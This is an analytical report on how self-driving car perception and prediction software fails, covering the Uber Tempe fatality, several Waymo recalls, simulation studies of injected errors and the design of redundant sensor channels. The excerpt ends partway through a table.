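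Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, the week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US car safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. That warning covered all kinds of interference, not just cases involving smoke. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA aims to complete broader competency standards for self-driving vehicles before the current presidential term ends.

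Under ISO 21448, the smoke was a triggering condition and the software's inability to handle it was a functional insufficiency, since nothing on the car is known to have broken. If emergency scenes recur as often as the official's warning implies, developers cannot treat them as rare surprises. They can stage smoke, flashing lights and roads that have not been cordoned off on a test track.

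## Investigations of unfamiliar objects and flooded roads

The Zoox file does not establish whether smoke hid the fire scene from the sensors or the software misjudged it. In three other cases, official records suggest that the software was at fault. An Uber test car detected a pedestrian in 2018 but predicted her path wrongly. Two Waymo robotaxis mispredicted the motion of the same towed pickup in 2023, and in 2026 another Waymo car detected floodwater and drove into it.

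### A pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system reported no sensor failure during the trip.

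Radar detected the woman first, when she was 107 metres ahead and the car was travelling at 71 km/h (44 mph). From there, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in about 65 metres. All the later labels in the table come from lidar data.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | None |
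| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
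| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, or "tracking history", and a typical goal for its label. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it usually treated the woman as stationary. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, it treated her as travelling along the left lane. It did not predict in either case that she would walk across the road.

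Uber's software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The tests with unfamiliar objects showed that many networks lack a label for objects outside their list of classes. Uber's software had such a label, but it did not protect the woman because the path prediction largely disregarded objects labelled this way.

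A tracking filter normally makes changing labels fairly harmless, since the object's positions still form a steady line across the road. Uber's design removed that protection. The labels changed almost at random, but each change caused the same error in the predicted path, so the system consistently mispredicted the paths of objects that were hard to classify and moved sideways.

Even the correct label might not have been enough, because Uber's software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a marked crossing. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian. In ISO 21448's terms, this was a gap in the specification for a common situation. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators told investigators they routinely encountered people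 crossing between junctions.

The sensors therefore picked up the woman in time, and the software detected an object. It did not identify her as a person or recognise that she was crossing, so it did not determine that the car needed to change course until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act, but it did not alert her. If a collision was still unavoidable by then, the car was designed to slow gradually instead of braking as hard as its limits allowed.

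A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that recognising the emergency late did more harm than suppressing braking for a second. Uber limited how hard the car could brake automatically and how quickly the braking could build up. If the car had begun to brake within those limits as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit the woman at 50 to 55 km/h instead of 63. To stop in time, it had to start braking about two seconds before the impact. By then the software had labelled her a bicycle, and that label would have been good enough if the software had also predicted that the bicycle was crossing.

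The limits on braking mattered more than the one-second delay. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, compared with Uber's limit of 0.71 g. If it had braked at 0.92 g from the start, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, and it had about 22 metres left when it recognised the emergency. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at low speed.

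The operator, who was supposed to act as the backup, was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

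### More sensors or a separate channel

A fourth kind of sensor would probably have changed little in this car. Radar and lidar had already detected the woman more than five seconds before impact, and the software merged data from all the sensors before predicting any paths. Another sensor would have sent more detections to the same tracker, and each disagreement over her label could have erased her tracking history again.

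A thermal camera, which detects body heat, might have helped. In the recording from the car's forward camera, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, so that camera could contribute little to the early labels. With a thermal camera, the software might have kept a steady "pedestrian" label and could then have worked out her speed. This would have avoided the software's flaw in her case, but the flaw would have remained for other objects that were hard to label.

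Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's tracking history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the car identified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, and avoided the collision. The result fits the view that the sensors had supplied enough information. It is weaker evidence of how the software would perform elsewhere, because Uber ran the test itself and had known the details of this crash for months.

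The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which used a radar and a camera. Volvo simulated the system's response to 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The system would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before the impact, but even a modest reduction in speed gave her time to leave the car's path. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic for a dark road. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy and an XC90. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

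Volvo's system, which had only two sensors but used separate software, might thus have prevented the death even though Uber's 20 sensors, all feeding one tracker, failed to. But Uber's system switched the Volvo system off whenever Uber's was driving, because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands and the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. The radars could have misread each other's signals, which made the shared frequencies a potential shared cause of failure. After the crash, Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system's commands took priority, and left the Volvo system on.

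### Two robotaxis and one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along a center turn lane. The pickup hung at an angle and stuck out into the lane to the right, where a Waymo robotaxi approaching from behind hit it with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo (2024) described the pickup as improperly towed.

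NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), submitted by Waymo, describes the defect as a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. The pickup was being towed backwards, with its steerable front wheels at the back. Those wheels were turned to one side, so the pickup kept running to the side instead of following the tow truck. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, called this a "persistent orientation mismatch", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*.

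Waymo has not published the path that its software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back behind the tow truck, leaving the lane clear, or that it would move in the direction its body was pointing. An error in predicted motion implies that the cars had detected the pickup, and nothing in the recall report suggests that a sensor failed. The cars apparently recognised the pickup as a vehicle, but they predicted its motion wrongly and drove into its path. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

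As with the woman in Tempe, the parts of the scene were ordinary. Waymo's cars must have encountered many pickups and tow trucks, but rarely a pickup moving backwards and sideways at once. Benchmarks for unfamiliar objects would not reveal this weakness, because they test whether software detects an object, not whether it predicts the object's movement.

### Errors shared across a fleet

The second collision would have been very unlikely if the two cars had erred independently. Suppose the software mispredicts one in 10,000 oddly towed vehicles, and five of a company's cars pass the same towed vehicle. The figures below compare cars that err independently with cars that all respond identically.

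| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of collisions | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Chance of at least two collisions | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that the next car also collides after one has | 1 in 10,000 | Certain |

Correlated misses by two sensors on one car lead to more crashes because one sensor is less likely to catch what the other misses. Two cars do not back each other up in this way, so running identical software does not change their average number of collisions. It does concentrate the collisions in the same places and at the same times.

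Real cars fall between the two columns, because they approach an object at different speeds, from different angles and in different traffic. The number of Waymo cars that passed the pickup safely is not public, so the two collisions are not enough to determine how strongly the errors were correlated. But the flaw was dangerous in practice because every Waymo car nearby shared it, and the tow truck was still on the road after the first collision.

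Waymo recalled all 444 affected cars. Like Zoox, it estimated a defect rate of 100%, because every recalled car had the faulty software. Waymo began installing new software on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January.

A later recall involves larger clusters of incidents. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one incident on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned motorway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The cause of these incidents is less clear, because Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

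Clusters like these also make crash statistics less informative. If n incidents have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent incidents. With a ρ of 0.5, the seven incidents of 18 May would count as fewer than two. An analyst who treated them as seven separate events would be too confident in the estimated incident rate. The same applies to trouble-free driving, since thousands of cars that spend a dry month in one city mostly test the same conditions over and over.

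In the second half of June, Waymo updated the recalled cars with software that recognised construction zones better and slowed the car if it might be in one. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into another construction zone in California, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department stressed that the incidents had recurred after Waymo's corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* lists a further recall for closed freeway lanes, for which the remedy is still in development.

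The November incidents weaken the case that developers can easily fix a consistent failure once they find it. A developer can use a recording to test new software on the same construction zone, but the next zone may have different signs, cones and traffic. It is not publicly known whether the cars failed in November for the same reason as in May. If so, the update was inadequate. Otherwise, construction zones cause several kinds of failure that need separate fixes.

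Some shared causes stop a fleet instead of leading it into danger. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that a power cut in San Francisco in 2025 stranded Waymo cars in the streets, and that at least 100 robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in April 2026. When 100 cars stop at once, they can block much of a district's traffic.

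### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, slowed down and drove into a flooded stretch of a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). The water swept it into a creek, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (2026). Nobody was injured.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and proceeded at reduced speed. The report describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads. The sensors registered the flood and the software recognised a possible danger, but the car responded too weakly. In Tempe, by contrast, the software recognised the danger only at the last moment.

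The word "potentially" may matter, because recognising water is easier than judging whether a car can cross it. Muddy water hides the road from a camera. A lidar pulse may glance off the surface and never return, as it does with puddles, and water reflects most of a radar wave. None of the three sensors reliably measures how deep muddy water is. Software could estimate the depth by comparing the height of the waterline with the height of the road on a detailed map. This fails if the flood has washed the road away, and it does not show how fast the water is flowing.

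The car therefore has to act on a probability. If p is the probability that the water is too deep, stopping has the lower expected cost when

p > C(stop) / (C(stop) + C(enter))

where C(stop) is the cost of stopping for harmless water and C(enter) is the cost of driving into a dangerous flood. If entering a flood is 1,000 times as costly, the car should stop whenever the probability exceeds about 0.1%. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 stops would be unnecessary. Stopping also costs more on a fast road, where another vehicle may hit the car from behind. This could explain why the defect concerned higher-speed roads, but Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

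The recall covered 3,791 vehicles across two generations of Waymo's driving system, again with an estimated defect rate of 100%. That fits a flaw in a shared rule for responding to water better than a fault in a particular sensor. SFist (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had also had trouble with water in cities besides San Antonio, including Austin, where people had filmed them stalling on flooded streets.

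### Restrictions, remedies and later floods

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather rules and changes to the cars' maps to restrict driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. It also suspended its service in San Antonio. TTNews (2026) reported in May that the cars were driving there again but not yet carrying customers.

These restrictions did not fix the software, which might still drive the car into deep water, so the car's safety depended on Waymo keeping it away from floods. In May, a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any alert about possible flash flooding. Waymo uses these alerts to plan its operations during floods, according to Claims Journal (2026). Restrictions based on the alerts are therefore least useful in sudden storms, which can flood a road before an alert is issued.

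Semafor describes footage of a Waymo car in Atlanta standing in water almost up to its headlights. Waymo does not appear to have published what the car detected. The car may have recognised the flood and continued, as in San Antonio, or failed to recognise it. A stricter rule about stopping helps only if the car recognises the water. Waymo suspended its service in six US cities after the May storms.

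On 11 May, NHTSA wrote in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the permanent remedy was still in development, and it required Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) mentions a software update before the Atlanta incident. This was probably the change to the operating limits, since Waymo said after Atlanta that it was still working on further software for flooded roads. As of early December 2026, no amended report or final remedy appears to be public.

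A storm in San Francisco on 18 November led to the opposite problem. Water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes of Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. If the car stopped because of the water, it took the safer action for itself but made the traffic jam worse. The stop does not show that Waymo had corrected the defect, because the recall concerned faster roads, and the cars may always have been more likely to stop on city streets.

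Another Waymo car sat disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard the same morning, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the car drove into deep water or the water rose around it. Waymo paused its Bay Area service around 11 a.m., after the storm had already caught several of its cars on the road.

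## How the consequences differ by type of failure

Perception errors that make the road seem safer than it is mainly endanger whatever is ahead of the car, while errors that make the road seem more dangerous mainly endanger the people behind. How long an error lasts often matters as much as its type.

### Six failures compared

In the table below, a "safe stop" means the car stops by itself because it has detected that it cannot continue safely. Engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre.

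| Failure | What the car does next | Who is most at risk | Can the next frame help? | Can an alert driver help? | Can a safe stop help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief miss | Usually continues to track the object, but may brake slightly late | Anyone very close to the car | Yes | Rarely needed | Rarely needed |
| Lasting miss | Drives on as if the road were clear | The person or vehicle ahead, and the car's occupants | No | Yes, if the driver sees the object | Only if something else triggers it |
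| Late detection | Brakes hard, but too late | The person or vehicle ahead, the occupants and traffic behind | No, the distance is already lost | Only by slowing down earlier | Only if it began earlier |
| Wrong label | Predicts the wrong movement | People who move differently from the prediction | Yes, if the software keeps earlier positions | Yes | Yes, if the car recognises its uncertainty |
| Wrong position | Brakes too early or too late, or steers too close | Anyone near the car's path | Only if the error is random | Sometimes | Yes, if the car notices the error |
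| Phantom | Brakes or swerves for nothing | Traffic behind or alongside | Yes, if the phantom disappears | Yes, by overriding the brakes | No, stopping is the hazard |

An error in an object's position can have the same effect as missing the object or detecting one that isn't there. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) groups errors by whether they understate or overstate the risk. If the software places a stopped car 20 metres too far away, the self-driving car brakes late, as it would after a brief miss, and if the software places that car too close, the self-driving car brakes unnecessarily.

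A lasting miss is the hardest failure to recover from because the car detects nothing to stop for. The driver may then be the only remaining safeguard, and a robotaxi has no driver. Uber's test car had an operator, but she was not watching the road.

### Errors injected into simulated cars

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated a car at a junction without traffic lights. Five vehicles with the right of way crossed ahead of it at up to 54 km/h, and the car had to find a gap between them. The researchers altered the list of objects after perception produced it and before the control software used it, so the results do not depend on which sensor caused an error.

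They ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them. The paper gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of a collision with and without injected errors. The collision rates in the last column are calculated from these ratios.

| Injected error | What changed | Odds ratio | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1.3% |
| Missed vehicle | One crossing vehicle disappeared | 5.2 | 6.3% |
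| Blind region | Every vehicle in a sector 40° to 60° wide disappeared | 4.9 | 6.0% |
| Wrong angle | All positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 | 3.2% |
| Phantom | A vehicle appeared where there was none | 2.2 | 2.8% |
| Delay | Information arrived 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 | 2.3% |
| Wrong distance | All distances changed by up to 100% | 1.5 | 1.9% |

Only the increase for wrong distances was small enough to be due to chance. The ranking depends heavily on the junction tested. All the traffic came from the left, and rotating the positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by seven, while rotating them to the left did not measurably increase the odds. There was also only crossing traffic, so nobody could hit the car from behind when it braked for an object that wasn't there. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision, but one of 0.29 seconds had no clear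 effect.

Nascimento and colleagues also compared brief and lasting errors. Each error had a set probability of between 1% and 50%. For brief errors, the software turned the error on or off at random every 14.5 milliseconds. For lasting errors, it did this only once, at the start, so any error lasted until the end of the run. Cars collided in 3.0% of the runs set up for brief errors and 4.8% of those set up for lasting errors.

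That comparison understates the danger of lasting errors. With the probabilities used, only about 18% of the runs in the second group should have contained an error. If all the extra collisions happened in those runs, about 21% of those runs ended in one. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often the errors actually occurred.

The paper's other main result is less convincing. The average closest distance to another vehicle was 8.6 metres without injected errors and 7.0 metres with them. In the lasting-error group, the average fell by 1.73 metres. If only 18% of those runs contained an error, the distance in the runs with errors would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres, more than the original 8.6. Some other difference between the two sets of simulations must have contributed. The collision counts seem less affected, because collisions were no more common than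 normal when the probability of an error was 1% or 5%.

### When half a second matters

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulates a car following other traffic, with errors that imitate the effects of attacks on lidar. The braking software would respond in the same way if the errors were accidental.

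In the highway scenario, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs when the vehicle ahead disappeared from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds. It did not crash in that scenario without injected errors. The braking software treated the returning vehicle as a new object and restarted its assessment of the danger, much as Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed. A tracker that retained the missing vehicle for half a second could have prevented many of these crashes, so the brief misses were dangerous largely because of the software's design.

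The other errors caused fewer crashes but still disrupted the car's driving:

- **Phantoms** triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, although most of these phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds.
- **Distances that were 20% too long** delayed braking by half a second on average.
- **Detections that flickered on and off** made the car alternate between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs.

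Requiring three consecutive detections before emergency braking reduced false braking by 64%. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced the crash rate after misses from 27.3% to 9.4%, but increased average travel time by 6.8%. Slowing down helps because it doesn't require identifying the missed object.

These figures are rough. Ganiuly and colleagues set emergency braking to begin when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away. They report that the car made an emergency stop in 6.1% of the normal runs, but also that the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds in those runs. Both can be true only if the car misjudged the time to collision, a possibility they do not discuss.

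### Most perception errors cause no crash

A car can miss a parked vehicle in another street without consequence. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) examined 1,200 simulated drives with the driving software Apollo and found that 11 ended in a collision, a needless stop or a wrong destination. In one collision, the software failed to detect a deer throughout the encounter.

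Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score misses and phantoms differently. For a miss, they calculate the hardest braking the car would need at any moment to avoid the object. For a phantom, they multiply the average braking it would demand by its duration, which gives the speed that the car would lose. If the car approaches an object at a relative speed of Δv, the braking required is

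a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

where R is the distance to the object and t is the reaction time. (The version for misses also allows for the object's own acceleration.)

In one road recording, a phantom object about 20 metres ahead lasted 19 seconds. It never required hard braking, but it would have slowed the car by 26 km/h in total. In another recording, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's lane for 16 seconds, yet avoiding it would have required only moderate braking of 2.4 metres per second squared. A lasting miss is therefore much more dangerous if the missed vehicle is stationary than if it is moving with the traffic.

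Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. Their method ignores lanes, so it wrongly classed many of the remaining errors as critical. About 90% of the missed cars it classed as critical were outside the self-driving car's path.

For cars in the nuScenes recordings, phantoms from a detector using lidar and a camera would have caused 92% less total speed loss than those from one lidar-only system. But the combined detector had 919 critical misses, compared with 696 for the lidar-only system. The two detectors also differed in design and in how they assigned confidence scores, so the camera may not explain these differences. A developer who looked only at phantoms would still have chosen the system with the higher number of critical misses.

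Oboril and colleagues estimate the crash rate by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the share of driving in which such an error would cause a crash. On German motorways, that share is about 20% for missing the vehicle ahead. To have at most one severe crash per 100,000 hours, roughly the human rate, a car could therefore make at most one serious miss every 20,000 hours. This calculation assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones, but in rain they often are.

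### Rain affects both detection and braking

Suppose a car travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and starts braking half a second after detecting it. The total stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. With illustrative decelerations of 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one, the car needs 57 metres to stop in the dry and 91 metres in the wet. Suppose also that rain cuts the distance at which the car detects the obstacle from 120 metres to 80.

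| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the obstacle at 120 m | Stops with 63 m to spare | Stops with 29 m to spare |
| Detects the obstacle at 80 m | Stops with 23 m to spare | Hits it at 9 m/s (33 km/h) |

Rain shortens the distance at which the sensors detect objects and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. Neither change causes a crash alone, but the two together can. If a developer tested the sensors in rain but assumed dry-road braking, then tested the brakes on a wet track but assumed normal detection distance, the car could pass both tests and still crash in real rain.

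Late detection is still much better than no detection, because a car that has slowed from 25 to 9 metres per second has only about 14% of its original kinetic energy.

The car would have avoided this crash at 84 km/h instead of 90, because it could then have stopped within 80 metres on the wet road. But to slow down before the obstacle appears, the car has to recognise both that its detection distance is shorter and that the road is slippery.

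A brief miss also does more harm in these conditions. If the car loses the obstacle for 0.4 seconds just after first detecting it, it travels another 10 metres before braking. On the dry road it still stops in time, but on the wet road with the shorter detection distance it hits the obstacle at about 13 metres per second instead of 9.

### When stopping is dangerous

A safe stop can fail for the same reason that made it necessary. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a car that detects a failure in its steering control and brakes to a standstill. If a slippery road has disrupted the steering, it also makes braking less effective, so the car may hit something before it stops. In another example, a traffic-jam system asks the driver to take over when it rains. If the driver does not respond, the car stops in its lane on a wet road.

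Needless braking is also a hazard, and the framework sets a separate safety requirement against it. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 after 354 owners complained that their Tesla Model 3 or Model Y had braked unexpectedly while using driver assistance. The agency knew of no resulting crashes or injuries at the time. Nascimento and colleagues cite reports that phantom braking in Teslas contributed to several incidents.

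The danger to the vehicle behind depends on how much speed the car loses. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after a reaction time of r seconds, the gap shrinks by

speed lost × r

Suppose that driver follows 30 metres behind at 25 metres per second and takes 1.5 seconds to react. A short phantom that slows the car by 5 metres per second reduces the gap by 7.5 metres. If the phantom lasts long enough to stop the car, the driver needs a gap of 37.5 metres but has only 30. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, they hit the stopped car at about 10 metres per second, slightly faster than the car hit its obstacle in the rain example.

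Oboril and colleagues likewise find that at 130 km/h on a motorway, a one-second phantom can cause a severe crash only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away. They therefore consider phantoms on motorways much less important than misses. But they assume that drivers react in only 0.5 seconds, so their severity model may underestimate the danger from phantoms.

Slowing gently is often a better first response to a doubtful detection than braking hard, because it gives the sensors more time and leaves the following driver more room. It is less useful when the object is already close.

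Even a correct decision to stop can endanger others if the car then blocks an emergency vehicle.

### Crashes by weather and light

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They matched crashes with similar circumstances and report odds ratios for automated vehicles of 0.335 in rain and 5.25 at dawn or dusk. They suggest that radar helps in rain and that changing light impairs cameras.

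Those explanations are plausible, but they cannot be tested with this data, because the study includes only crashes and not how far vehicles drove in each condition. If automated vehicles had the same crash risk as people in all weather but did a third as large a share of their driving in rain, the odds ratio for rain would be about a third. A fleet that did more of its driving at dusk would have more of its crashes then, even if its sensors worked perfectly.

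The unmatched figures also differ from the headline results. In the combined automated and assisted group, 3.5% of crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of human crashes. Rain was present in 11% of the combined group's crashes and 5% of human crashes. Most of the difference in rain crashes comes from driver assistance. The published figures imply that about 18% of driver-assistance crashes happened in rain, compared with 4% to 5% of automated vehicles' crashes.

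The results for rain and dusk may also partly reflect human driving. A person was driving the automated vehicle in 72% of the 67 crashes in which it hit a human-driven vehicle from behind.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that automated vehicles rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. For human-driven vehicles, the two numbers are equal. The comparison covers driverless operation from 2021 to 2024 and crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Abdel-Aty and Ding's figures for vehicles in automated mode give nearly the same ratio, about 19 to 161.

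The low ratio could mean that automated vehicles rarely hit the vehicle ahead, that they brake abruptly and other vehicles hit them more often, or both. The data does not rule out abrupt braking. Jang sees no sign of the second explanation, because automated vehicles were not unusually likely to be stationary when a rear-end crash happened. But a car that brakes for an object that isn't there may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it, and automated vehicles were moving in 48% of these crashes, compared with 35% for human-driven vehicles.

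Crash rates per mile are some evidence that phantom braking is not a large problem at Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Other drivers also hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. Phantom braking may still cause some of these rear-end crashes, but too few to cancel Waymo's overall advantage.

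An overall crash rate can hide poor performance in rare weather. If a fleet drove 2% of its miles in rain and crashed three times as often per mile there as in dry weather, a 68% advantage over human drivers would fall only to about 67%. To detect the difference, researchers need crash counts and mileage for each condition. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes the same difficulty for comparisons by time of day and uses a new source of mileage data to create separate benchmarks for human drivers.

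Crash videos cannot fill this gap. *SAVeD* (2025), a collection of social media videos, found that vehicles with driver assistance were more often at fault in rain, snow, unlit darkness and on slippery roads. But people choose which videos to post, and human drivers also make more mistakes in these conditions.

Withdrawing cars in bad weather makes the statistics even harder to interpret. In the earlier example with drizzle and downpours, if a company parked its cars during every downpour, each sensor's miss rate in rain would fall from 10% to 2.5%, even though the sensors had not improved. Low crash rates would then be evidence that the service was safe within its operating limits, but not that the cars could drive safely in a downpour.

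The withdrawal can also fail, as when storms reached Waymo's cars on the road before the company paused its service. To measure that risk, researchers would need to know how many miles the cars drove in weather beyond their operating limits and how many crashes occurred during those miles.

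## Designs meant to keep sensor failures apart

Developers can design a car to keep working despite a shared cause of sensor failure, or they can restrict where and when it drives to avoid that cause. Much of the evidence for each design comes from companies that sell it, and none of them appears to have published how often its sensors fail together.

### Two channels that can each drive

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, calls its design True Redundancy. The cameras form one channel, the radar and lidar form another, and each channel produces its own picture of the surroundings. According to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company tested the channels in separate fleets, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar. The finished car relies mainly on the camera channel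 and uses the other as a backup.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, argues against combining all the sensors in a single channel. He worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye, and led Mobileye's work on standards. He argues that if the software relies on all three sensors to build one picture, mud on a camera lens or a metal plate that interferes with the radar can spoil the whole picture. In this design, the sensors' views overlap, but none can support driving without the others. If a car has two complete channels and one fails, it can continue on the other.

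Weast also argues that the split makes testing feasible. His goal is at most one dangerous perception failure in 10 million hours. If two independent channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, the joint-failure formula gives one joint failure in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate one channel's failure rate within a few months.

In the paper, Weast mistakenly equates 10 million hours at 30 mph with 30 billion miles, which makes the alternative look harder than it is. The correct figure is 300 million miles. Showing the rate with 95% confidence would take about 900 million miles without a dangerous failure, and Weast points out that every software update restarts the count. A small developer could not drive that far, but a large fleet conceivably could. Waymo's robotaxis have already covered about 220 million miles without a driver, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says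 camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*.

The argument for less testing also depends on the channels failing independently, as Gottschalk and colleagues stressed. To meet Weast's goal, the radar and lidar channel can share at most about one in 1,000 of the camera channel's dangerous failures. If it shares one in 100, both channels fail together about once in a million hours, ten times as often as the goal allows. Showing that the share is as low as one in 1,000 takes about 30 million hours of driving, as much as the direct test, as in the earlier calculation for German traffic.

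Mobileye states in its current safety methodology that separating the sensors "increases" independence. It then calculates the chance of a miss by multiplying the two channels' miss rates, which is correct only if the channels are fully independent. It also tests its perception software on recordings covering billions of miles from customers' cars with driver assistance. Most of these cars have no lidar, so Mobileye can use the recordings to find the camera channel's mistakes but not to measure how often the other channel shares them.

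Mobileye has a commercial interest in these claims. It sells the system and, according to CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026), plans to start its own US robotaxi service with about 100 cars in 2027. However, its leaders no longer base their argument on failure rates alone. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call a long average time between failures critical but insufficient, and add a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risks.

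### What the two channels still share

| Cause of failure | Does separating the channels help? |
|---|---|
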